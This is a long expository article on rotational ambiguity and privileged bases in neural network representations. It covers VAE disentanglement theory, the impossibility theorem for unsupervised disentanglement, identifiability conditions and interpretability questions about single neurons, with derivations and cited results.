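# Rotational ambiguity and privileged bases: when the single coordinates of a neural network carry meaning

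## Coordinates, directions and rotations: what is being asked

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called the layer's representation of that input, or its activation vector. In some networks, each number has roughly its own meaning. One might represent the angle of a face, for example, and another the length of the hair. In other networks, an engineer could replace the list with a new one in which each number is a weighted sum of the old ones, adjust the next layer to match, and the network would still compute exactly what it did before. This freedom is called rotational ambiguity. A privileged basis is a set of axes that something in the network or its training distinguishes from all others.

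Two groups of researchers face this problem, and the geometry is the same for both. Those who work on disentangled representation learning want to train networks in which each coordinate tracks one factor of the data. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer existing networks, and they need to know whether to study individual neurons or combinations of them.

### One point, many sets of axes

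Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, and for some photograph they are (3, 4). We can plot them as a point three units to the right of the origin and four up. If we rotate the axes until the horizontal one passes through the point, its coordinates become (5, 0). The point itself has not moved, so it is still 5 units from the origin, and its distances to the points for all other photographs are unchanged. The same is true in a real layer, which has hundreds or thousands of axes.

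Algebraically, such a tilt is an orthogonal matrix. A square matrix $U$ is orthogonal if $U^\top U = I$, where $U^\top$ is $U$ with rows and columns exchanged and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying by $U$ preserves all lengths and angles, and multiplying by $U^\top$ afterwards restores the original vector. The tilt above is the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Some orthogonal matrices also mirror the space and so are not strictly rotations, but *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) calls them all rotations for brevity, and the difference rarely matters for this subject.

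A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. A representation's value along that direction is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the vector's component on that axis. A coordinate is the value along a direction that has a single component of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Rotating a representation therefore removes no directions and only changes which ones are coordinates.

That can still do a good deal of damage, as an example from Rolínek and colleagues makes clear. Imagine an ideal representation of face photographs that consists of three numbers: $a$ for azimuth (how far the head is turned to the side), $s$ for skin brightness and $h$ for hair length. Multiplying it by a rotation matrix gives three new numbers:

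$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h \\ z_2 &= 0.25a + 0.75s - 0.61h \\ z_3 &= -0.61a + 0.61s + 0.50h \end{aligned}$$

The new list holds as much information about the face as the old one, so a network that has to redraw the photograph can first undo the rotation and then proceed as before. But turning the head by one unit, with skin and hair unchanged, now changes all three numbers, by 0.75, 0.25 and −0.61. Knowing $z_1$ alone isn't much help either, because a value of 0.75 fits both a head turned by one unit and a head facing forward with skin three units brighter. No single coordinate represents azimuth any more, or anything else a person would think to name.

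The weighted sum $0.75z_1 + 0.25z_2 - 0.61z_3$ still recovers azimuth, up to the rounding in the printed figures. But this requires knowing which direction to look along, and with a trained network we are not given the matrix.

### Does each latent match one factor?

Disentanglement research mostly uses pairs of networks. An encoder compresses an input $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called the latents, and a decoder is trained to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Trained together, the two form an autoencoder. Reconstruction alone does not favor one set of latents over a rotated copy, because the decoder can learn to undo the rotation, as in the face example.

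A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a prior. Its encoder produces a small cloud instead of a single point: a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a spread for each coordinate, from which training draws $z$ at random. The prior $p(z)$ is a distribution over latents that the designer fixes in advance, in practice the standard Gaussian $N(0, I)$. This prior is isotropic, meaning that it looks the same from every direction. For each input $x$, training tries to make the following quantity large:

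$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \; - \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's cloud for $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to $x$ given $z$. The expectation is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can rebuild $x$ despite the noise. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the cloud for $x$ departs from the prior. Shrinking the clouds and moving them apart helps reconstruction by making inputs easier to distinguish, but it also raises the KL divergence, so training has to balance the two. The expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the data, which takes too much computation to calculate directly. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term by a weight β.

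Researchers in this area ask whether a representation is disentangled, meaning that each latent responds to one underlying factor of the data and is relatively insensitive to the others. The answer depends on the axes as well as the information, since the rotated face representation contains everything the ideal one does but fails the test. It is puzzling that VAE-based models led the disentanglement benchmarks when Rolínek and colleagues wrote, because the idealised objective with an isotropic prior has the same value for every rotation of the latents.

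### Does each neuron match one feature?

Mechanistic interpretability studies networks that were not designed to have readable numbers. Much of their computation happens in multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the output of such a layer as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ mixes the numbers of the input $h$, the function $\sigma$ acts on each resulting number separately, and $W_2$ mixes them again; $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets. The simplest common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons are the outputs of $\sigma$.

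In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, MLP layers alternate with attention layers. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP layers transform each vector separately. Both take their input from the stream through a linear map (multiplication by a matrix) and add their output back through another. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded from this that, leaving aside a normalisation step, one could rotate the stream and every matrix connected to it without changing the model's behaviour.

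In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or grammatical number in a sentence. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. Each feature $i$ has a vector $W_i$, and when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. Older evidence for this view comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model learns for words. The vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The view is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list a fair number of counterexamples. Where it holds, a neuron matches a feature when the feature's vector points along that neuron's axis.

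The question is whether each neuron matches one feature, which is also the question of disentanglement. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which studies image classifiers and image generators unit by unit, already calls the units that people can interpret "disentangled".

### Three claims that share a name

"Privileged basis" has more than one meaning. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, look for a privileged basis in the statistics of a trained model's activations. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, call an axis privileged if it recurs across separately trained systems or lines up with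 an interpretable feature. These are at least three different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

One claim is that the basis is architecturally privileged, meaning that an operation of the network singles out the axes. Anyone can check this from the network's design before training. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives a simple example where the axes are not singled out, a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. Inserting any orthogonal matrix $O$ after the first layer and its inverse before the second gives $W_2O^{-1}OW_1x$, which is the same function, so the function does not determine what a single coordinate between the layers represents. Adding a ReLU between the layers generally breaks this equivalence, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

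Another claim is that the axes of a trained network differ measurably from random directions, whatever the cause. Such axes are empirically favoured, and we can find them only by measurement. An architecturally privileged basis does not guarantee them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which describes a tool for detecting whether activations cluster around privileged axes, allows for activations that align with those axes, anti-align with them, or show no relation to them. Favoured axes also appear where the architecture gives no reason to expect them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah observed extreme values in some coordinates of the residual stream, whereas a large feature in an arbitrary basis should be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

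The strongest claim is that each axis carries a single interpretable meaning. Testing it requires an outside standard for what counts as a meaning, while testing the other two claims does not. A neuron with a single interpretable meaning is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

An architecture can single out the coordinate axes without giving each neuron a single meaning. Suppose a layer with two ReLU neurons outputs (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a car and (1, 1) for a dog. ReLU singles out the two axes, but the first neuron is active for both cats and dogs, and the second for both cars and dogs. The next layer can still tell the three apart if only one ever appears at a time, but a picture with both a cat and a car would give the same output as a dog.

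Training can produce codes of this kind. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained a small network to pass ten artificial features through five ReLU neurons and reconstruct them. It varied how often each feature was present and examined the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting. When a feature was present about half the time or more, each neuron served one feature. Between about 20% and 50%, the three most important features kept a neuron each, and the next three shared the remaining two neurons in a binary code much like the one for cats, cars and dogs. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, every neuron helps represent four features. The ReLU was present at every setting, and only the data changed. The paper doubts how far this result carries over to real models, because the task doesn't require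 the ReLU and the network bypasses it where possible, but one counterexample is enough to refute the inference.

De Varda and colleagues treat recurrence and meaning as independent, so an axis could reappear across models without matching anything a person can name. Axes can also matter to a network without recurring. In the image classifiers that Brown and colleagues studied, retraining the later layers could not make up for a random rotation of the earlier ones, yet networks trained from different random weights did not converge on a common set of axes.

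### Single units against random directions

Whether the axes are privileged determines what we can learn by looking at one unit. De Varda and colleagues point out that if the axes are arbitrary, reading single neurons recovers nothing that a random direction would not, and only methods that work with directions or subspaces make sense. If the axes are privileged, studying neurons is justified, and methods whose results don't change under rotation miss something. Those methods include standard scores for comparing a model with another model or with a brain, when the scores depend only on distances between points.

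This makes the random direction the natural control for any claim about a neuron. If the images that most excite a unit all show the same kind of object, that is little evidence that the unit is special when random combinations of units have equally consistent sets of images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used several methods of analysis and found no distinction between individual units and random combinations of them in the high layers of vision networks. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a contrary finding from later work on vision, that unit directions match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

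A neuron that responds to several things may still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all units would, so polysemanticity does not by itself show whether single coordinates carry meaning. De Varda and colleagues found such an advantage, on average, for residual-stream coordinates in 12 language models. They also searched for the rotation that best aligned the coordinates with other models, brain recordings and linguistic features, and found that the models' own axes were much less well aligned than the rotated ones.

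## Why an isotropic prior cannot choose axes

An isotropic prior has no axes for the latents of a VAE to line up with. Rolínek and colleagues proved that, under the idealised objective, the data and the decoder don't supply any either, so every orientation of the latents scores equally well. This holds for any dataset.

### The same score for every rotation

We can build a second encoder and decoder from any existing pair and any orthogonal matrix $U$. The new encoder multiplies the old encoder's output by $U$, and the new decoder multiplies its input by $U^\top$ before applying the old decoder.

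The likelihood of an image $x$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to it, averaged over all the latents that the prior might produce. Writing $p(x|\cdot)$ for the old decoder throughout, the likelihood under the new decoder is

$$p_U(x) = \int p(z)\,p(x\,|\,U^\top z)\,dz = \int p(Uw)\,p(x\,|\,w)\,dw = \int p(w)\,p(x\,|\,w)\,dw = p(x)$$

The second integral comes from substituting $w = U^\top z$, which needs no correction factor because an orthogonal matrix leaves volumes unchanged. The third integral replaces $p(Uw)$ with $p(w)$, because the prior is isotropic. This is the only step that depends on the prior's shape. The result is the old likelihood. Since this holds for every image, the log-likelihood of the whole data set is the same for both pairs.

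VAEs train on a lower bound to the log-likelihood, so the bound needs its own argument. Its reconstruction term does not change, because the new decoder undoes the rotation. For the KL term, suppose the encoder's cloud for $x$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each latent on its diagonal and the covariances between latents elsewhere. With $d$ latents, the divergence from the standard Gaussian is

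$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \log\det\Sigma - d\big)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The new encoder's cloud has mean $U\mu$ and covariance $U\Sigma U^\top$. Rotation preserves the length of $\mu$, and the trace and determinant of $U\Sigma U^\top$ equal those of $\Sigma$, so the KL term stays the same too. Multiplying that term by β, as the β-VAE does, makes no difference.

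The proof by Rolínek and colleagues also covers encoder clouds that are not Gaussian. The lower bound equals $\log p(x)$ minus the divergence between the encoder's cloud and the true posterior, the distribution of the latents given $x$ that the prior and decoder imply. Changing to the new pair applies the same rotation to the cloud and the posterior, which leaves the divergence between them unchanged.

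This argument assumes that the designer allows the rotated encoder. For example, if a cloud has variance 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, a 45-degree rotation makes both variances 0.505 and the covariance 0.495. The encoder must therefore be able to output nonzero covariances. Standard VAE encoders cannot, because they use only diagonal covariance matrices, and the proof does not cover the objective as implemented with that restriction. The restriction comes from the encoder, however, and not from the prior or the likelihood. Rolínek and colleagues conclude that, on the basis of those two, nobody can claim to have designed these methods to produce disentangled representations.

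### Independent coordinates that name no axes

The distribution $N(0, I)$ has no preferred coordinates. This may seem odd, because its density is a product with one factor per coordinate, $p(z) = p(z_1)\,p(z_2)\cdots p(z_d)$. It describes $d$ independent quantities, much as one might describe the separate factors behind an image.

Each factor of the joint density is proportional to $e^{-z_i^2/2}$, so their product is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2 + \cdots + z_d^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance. If azimuth, skin brightness and hair length were independent standard Gaussians, the three mixtures from the face example would be too, so testing the mixtures for independence could not reveal that they were mixtures.

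No other distribution behaves this way. By a classical theorem named after James Clerk Maxwell, who used the argument in 1860 to derive the velocities of molecules in a gas, a distribution with independent coordinates that is also rotation invariant must be a Gaussian with mean zero and equal variances. The proof is short if we assume a continuous, positive density. In two dimensions, a quarter turn swaps the axes, so both coordinates have the same density $f$. Rotation invariance then means that $f(a)f(b)$ depends only on $a^2 + b^2$, and therefore equals its value at the point $(\sqrt{a^2+b^2},\,0)$:

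$$f(a)\,f(b) = f\big(\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\big)\,f(0)$$

We divide both sides by $f(0)^2$, take logarithms and write $\ell(t) = \log\big(f(\sqrt{t})/f(0)\big)$, which gives $\ell(a^2) + \ell(b^2) = \ell(a^2 + b^2)$. The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of $t$. So $f$ is a Gaussian, with $f(a)$ proportional to $e^{-ca^2}$, where $c$ is positive because the total probability is finite.

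For a designer who wants independent factors, the Gaussian is convenient, but it is the only option from which the axes cannot be recovered. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when the latents are isotropic Gaussian, no criterion based only on their distribution can detect a rotation. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, would break the symmetry.

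### What non-Gaussian sources can do

Suppose two independent latents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are each uniform between −1 and 1, so their points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The first reaches its maximum of about 1.41 only where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both 1, and there the second must be 0. The new coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, so a test for independence can find the original axes.

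Independent component analysis (ICA) makes use of this. Its linear form models the data as $x = As$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix and $s$ contains independent sources, such as several voices that reach several microphones in different proportions. Transforming the data linearly so that they have variance 1 in every direction undoes $A$ except for a rotation, and ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the outputs independent. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, state the classical guarantee that if at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine $A$ and $s$ up to the order, scale and sign of the sources. If two sources were Gaussian, every rotation in their plane would fit the data equally well. A single Gaussian source causes no such ambiguity, because its axis is fixed once the others are found.

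Replacing the VAE's Gaussian prior with a non-Gaussian one would remove the rotational ambiguity if the decoder were linear. But VAEs have nonlinear decoders, which can undo much more than a rotation.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the repair fails in general. Let $d > 1$, and let $z$ have any distribution $P$ whose density factorises as $p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^d p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many bijective functions $f$ from the support of $z$ (the region where its values can fall) to itself such that

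$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for almost every } u \text{ and all } i, j, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u \text{ in the support}$$

The left condition means that a small change in any coordinate of $z$ changes every coordinate of $f(z)$, so the two sets of latents are completely entangled. The right condition means that $z$ and $f(z)$ have the same distribution.

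The proof constructs $f$ explicitly, by turning the problem back into the Gaussian one:

1. Replace each coordinate with its quantile, the probability of a smaller value. This gives independent coordinates that are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each quantile with the value that has the same quantile in a standard Gaussian. The coordinates are now independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries. The coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians, but each depends on all the old ones.
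4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, coordinate by coordinate, to return to the original distribution.

A suitable matrix is $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a unit vector whose first component is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and whose other components are equal to each other. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many functions $f$.

For two latents and $\alpha = 0.2$, the matrix has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). If both latents are uniform between 0 and 1, $f$ leaves the center, (0.5, 0.5), where it is. Suppose the first latent then rises to 0.84 while the second stays at 0.5. Step 2 turns this point into (1, 0), the matrix turns that into (0.6, −0.8), and converting back to quantiles gives about (0.73, 0.21). Changing one factor has therefore changed both new coordinates, one up and one down. Over the whole data set, though, the new coordinates are spread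 evenly over the same square as the old ones.

If the prior is a standard Gaussian, steps 1 and 2 cancel out and $f$ is multiplication by $A$, so the rotation argument for the likelihood is a special case. For any other prior, $f is nonlinear$. A linear decoder could not compensate for it, which is why the theorem doesn't contradict the ICA guarantee. A flexible nonlinear decoder can apply the inverse of $f$ and then proceed as before, so it produces exactly the same distribution of images from the entangled latents as the old decoder did from the disentangled ones. A learning method given only images cannot determine which set of latents generated them, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one set must be entangled with respect to the other.

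Collecting more data does not help, because the two models give the data the same distribution. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen reached a similar conclusion for nonlinear ICA in 1999. Locatello and colleagues consider their explicit construction of completely entangled latents to be new. Their theorem covers only factorised priors, though they expect something similar to hold for others.

### More than 14,000 models

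An impossibility theorem about all conceivable data sets does not determine how well methods work on the data sets people use. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the journal version of the same work, trained six VAE variants on eight image data sets. Each variant adds a term or weight meant to encourage disentanglement, and they tried six strengths of it, with 50 random seeds per setting. This produced more than 14,000 models, all with the same convolutional architecture and ten latents. They scored every model with several published measures of disentanglement, which compare the latents with the known factors behind each image.

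The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues found that the method alone explained 37% of the variance in a model's score on average, and that the method and the strength of the regularisation together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which determines the initial weights, among other things. In many cases, a model with a poor setting outscored one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

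A user of unsupervised learning can't train 50 models and keep the one with the best disentanglement score, because computing the score requires labels for the true factors, which the user doesn't have. Quantities that can be computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, the KL term and the lower bound itself, showed no clear pattern of correlation with disentanglement. This is roughly what one would expect for the lower bound, since it changes little with the choice of axes.

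Another idea is to find good settings on a labeled data set and reuse them elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues picked the best-scoring setting on one data set and checked how often, with a different seed, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model. It did so 81.9% of the time on the same data set with the same measure, 59.6% on a different data set, and 52.7% when the measure also changed, which is barely better than chance. Even with a good setting, the user still can't tell its good runs from its bad ones.

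The study is also relevant to whether latents should be made independent. Several of the methods penalise statistical dependence between the latents, and with minor exceptions they made the sampled latents uncorrelated. However, people usually use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and for many models the means were considerably more correlated than the samples. With the β-VAE, stronger regularisation made the samples less correlated but the means more correlated.

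These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it, because all the models had an encoder with a separate variance for each latent, which biased them towards particular axes. Some runs did disentangle well, but the study shows that the biases common in 2019 were too weak or too erratic to rely on. As the paper acknowledges, the study was also narrow in scope, since it used mostly synthetic images with a handful of independent factors and varied neither the architecture nor the number of latents.

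### Which assumptions are enough

The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, but the processes that generate real data are not arbitrary, as Locatello and colleagues accept. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that biases in the model and the data may be sufficient in practice, because some models may naturally converge to the true latents and not to an entangled copy. Both kinds of bias are necessary, because the model has to prefer some solutions to others and the data have to make the preferred solution the right one.

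Much of the theoretical work since then has tried to prove which assumptions make the latents identifiable, meaning that all models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data have the same latents, up to some stated ambiguity. Single coordinates can still be interpreted if the ambiguity only reorders them, flips their signs or stretches each one along its own axis, but not if it leaves a rotation undetermined, because a rotation can mix them.

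Limiting the decoder is one option, but it may not be enough on its own to fix the axes. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026) cites a result for latents drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. If the noise has a known distribution and the decoder is piecewise affine and never maps two latents to the same output, the data determine the latents up to an invertible affine map. This rules out curved distortions like the function $f$ above, but the latents can still be rotated, stretched and sheared. The paper notes that its own fitted model does not satisfy the conditions, since it has a smooth nonlinearity and learns the noise level.

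Pairs of related observations, such as consecutive video frames, get closer. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a method that trains an encoder with no decoder at all. It pulls the representations of the two frames together while keeping the overall distribution of representations at $N(0, I)$. They assume that the true latents are standard Gaussian and change from frame to frame as

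$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between frames. A part of the representation that is linear in $z$ has correlation $\rho$ from one frame to the next, a quadratic part $\rho^2$, a cubic part $\rho^3$ and so on. Any curvature therefore makes the two frames agree less, and the best representation is exactly $Qz$ for some orthogonal matrix $Q$. The training objective cannot determine $Q$, for the reason we have already seen.

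Switching to a non-Gaussian distribution does not solve this problem. Klindt and colleagues also prove that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the method guarantees linear recovery when the latents are independent and change from frame to frame by a fixed rule with additive noise. The same assumption that guarantees linear recovery therefore prevents the method from identifying the axes. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that this uniqueness does not extend to every non-Euclidean latent space; the spaces it considers include the sphere of viewing directions around an object.

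Whether the leftover rotation matters depends on how the representation is used. Klindt and colleagues prove that an agent can plan equally well in the rotated space if its costs are unaffected by rotation. Zheng and colleagues describe a case where the rotation does matter, in which a household robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent mixes the two positions, changing that latent also moves the knife.

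Extra information about each observation can fix the axes. Khemakhem and colleagues show this for latents that are independent given some further variable, such as the time segment or group an observation comes from, and whose distribution changes enough with that variable. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) describes this variable as breaking the rotational symmetry. For example, if one latent varies a lot in the morning and little in the evening, and another does the opposite, the cloud of latents is stretched along a different axis in each period, so a rotation would be detectable. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) calls such conditioning information a central way to restore identifiability. It is a mild form of supervision, because someone has to record the variable but nobody has to label the factors.

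Without extra information, the true axes can only be identified from how the latents affect the observations. Zheng and colleagues start where Klindt and colleagues stop, with latents known up to a rotation, and search for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latents and observed variables. Suppose an object's position affects pixels 1, 2 and 3, and its color affects pixels 3 and 4, which makes five dependencies. If we replace the two latents with their sum and difference, each new latent affects all four pixels, which makes eight. They prove that their method recovers the true latents up to order and sign if two conditions hold: no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and the effects of different latents on a variable never cancel out systematically. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another.

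Earlier conditions of this kind are stricter. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) relies on anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on a single latent. If each latent has an anchor feature, no two latents can affect the same set of observed variables. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) also starts from the pattern of which latents affect which observations, and proves that each latent can be recovered up to a transformation of that latent alone. For discrete latents, *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) finds that suitable limits on this pattern leave undetermined only the order of the coordinates and the names of their levels.

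Counting effects does not help if every latent affects every pixel to some extent. Nguyen and Fu instead use the strengths of the effects. For each observed variable, they list how strongly it responds to each latent. They treat each list as a point and require the points to spread out enough to nearly fill a diamond-shaped region whose corners lie on the latent axes. Roughly, each latent must dominate at least one observed variable that it pushes up and another that it pushes down. A diamond, unlike a ball, changes when rotated, so the condition can fix the axes without assuming that the latents are independent. Nguyen and Fu prove that the latents can be recovered up to order and an invertible rescaling of each one.

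In one test, Nguyen and Fu mixed correlated Gaussian latents linearly, so the latents' distribution could not help identify the axes. With five latents and 60 observed variables, the recovered latents had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ones, compared with 0.53 for a plain autoencoder. But they generated this mixture to approximately satisfy their condition, which requires at least twice as many observed variables as latents. In a harder nonlinear test with three latents, their method explained 90% of the variance in the true latents when there were 40 observed variables. With only three observed variables, it explained 55%, about the same as the plain autoencoder.

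The most direct challenge to the impossibility claim comes from Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They propose that two factors are distinct because they change the observation in perpendicular directions. If $x = g(z)$ is the true generating function, the vectors $\partial g/\partial z_i$ and $\partial g/\partial z_j$ must be orthogonal at every point. With further conditions on the smoothness of $g$ and on how these directions may vary, they prove that independent latents are identifiable up to order and a rescaling of each coordinate, provided that at most one is Gaussian. Linear ICA has the same restriction on Gaussian latents. It is necessary here because, if $g$ leaves Gaussian latents as they are, a rotated version of $g$ also has perpendicular effects and produces the same data.

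Their other theorem does not assume that the factors are independent, only that every combination of their values can occur. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated, but high altitude and warmth can still occur together, as in a heated room on a mountain.

To test this, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that compute the likelihood exactly. All of them fitted the data about equally well. The ordinary flows consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects often came close to perfect recovery. In half of the settings, the factors were independent and the flow's prior was a standard Gaussian. This prior favours independent latents, but that was evidently not enough to recover the factors.

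The result of Simon and colleagues is best seen as an example of what Locatello and colleagues asked for, an explicit bias together with the class of data it suits. Simon and colleagues present it as overturning the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the 2019 theorem still holds for models outside that class. The data in their experiments came from functions built to have perpendicular effects, and real images may not come from such functions.

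## How a diagonal encoder aligns VAE latents by accident

VAEs often align their latents with the factors of the data, even though the idealised objective has the same value for every rotation of the latents. Rolínek and colleagues trace this to a shortcut in the standard encoder, whose noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. Designers presumably chose this to save computation rather than to align the latents, hence the "by accident" in the paper's title.

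Because of this restriction, a standard encoder usually cannot compensate for a rotation of the latents. The rotated decoder gives the data the same likelihood, but the encoder's distribution has the wrong shape, so the lower bound falls. Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin (2019), in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, show this for a linear model with Gaussian latents. In the best orientation, the log-likelihood and the lower bound are both −17.82 nats (units of the natural logarithm). After a 45-degree rotation, the log-likelihood is unchanged, but the bound falls to −57.16.

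The exception is a cloud with equal variances, which is round and looks the same after any rotation. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, use a classical theorem about Gaussians to show that full rotational symmetry holds only in this case. If all the variances differ, the only remaining symmetries are reordering the latents and flipping their signs.

### Active and passive latents

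A trained VAE typically uses only some of its latents. For a passive latent, the encoder outputs a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 whatever the input, and the decoder ignores the sampled value. For an active latent, the variance is far below 1. Rolínek and colleagues call this division the polarized regime. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) describes a model with 15 latents trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Seven latents had variances below 0.1 and an average KL divergence from the prior of about 8. The other eight had an average KL divergence of about 0.003.

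With a diagonal covariance matrix, the KL term is a sum over latents of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance of latent $j$. A passive latent contributes almost nothing. For an active one, $\sigma_j^2$ is tiny compared with $-\log\sigma_j^2$, so we can drop it. Rolínek and colleagues checked this simplification on five data sets with two sizes of latent space each. In all ten settings, the simplified KL term came within 3% of the true one early in training and stayed there for at least the last 90% of it.

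### A fixed budget of precision

The reconstruction error also has two parts, if we measure it by squared distance and assume that the noise does not shift the average output. One part is the error the decoder would make without noise, and the other is the error that the noise adds. To estimate the second part, we approximate the decoder near each point by its Jacobian $J$, a matrix whose column $c_j$ gives the change in the output per unit of latent $j$. Since the noise in different latents is independent, the expected noise cost is

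$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_j \|c_j\|^2\,\sigma_j^2$$

Making every $\sigma_j$ tiny would nearly eliminate this loss but make the KL term huge. Rolínek and colleagues therefore hold the KL term fixed and ask how best to distribute the noise among the latents. Rotating the latents does not change the length of the mean vector, so fixing the KL term fixes the sum of $-\log \sigma_j^2$, or equivalently the product of the noise scales. They describe this as a budget of precision, since $-\log\sigma_j$ behaves roughly like the number of significant digits latent $j$ can carry.

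For a given decoder with $d$ active latents, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives the best distribution:

$$\sum_{j=1}^d \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2 \;\ge\; d\,\Big(\prod_{j=1}^d \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/d}$$

The two sides are equal when every latent contributes equally to the cost, so latents with large effects should have little noise. Because the budget fixes the product of the $\sigma_j$, the lowest achievable cost depends only on the product of the column lengths.

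Rotating the latents changes the columns but not the volume of the slanted box they span. That volume is at most the product of the column lengths, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal, so the product is smallest when they are orthogonal.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that turns two latents, $x$ and $y$, into the three outputs $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. Its columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3. If the product of the two noise scales is fixed at 1, equal noise in both latents adds 50 + 3 = 53 to the expected squared error. The added error is smallest, at $2\sqrt{50 \times 3} \approx 24.5$, when $\sigma_x^2$ is about 0.245 and $\sigma_y^2$ is about 4.08. Each latent then contributes about 12.25.

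If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the squared column lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest loss rises to $2\sqrt{30.5 \times 22.5} \approx 52.4$. The two latents then affect the output almost equally, so moving precision from one to the other reduces the loss very little.

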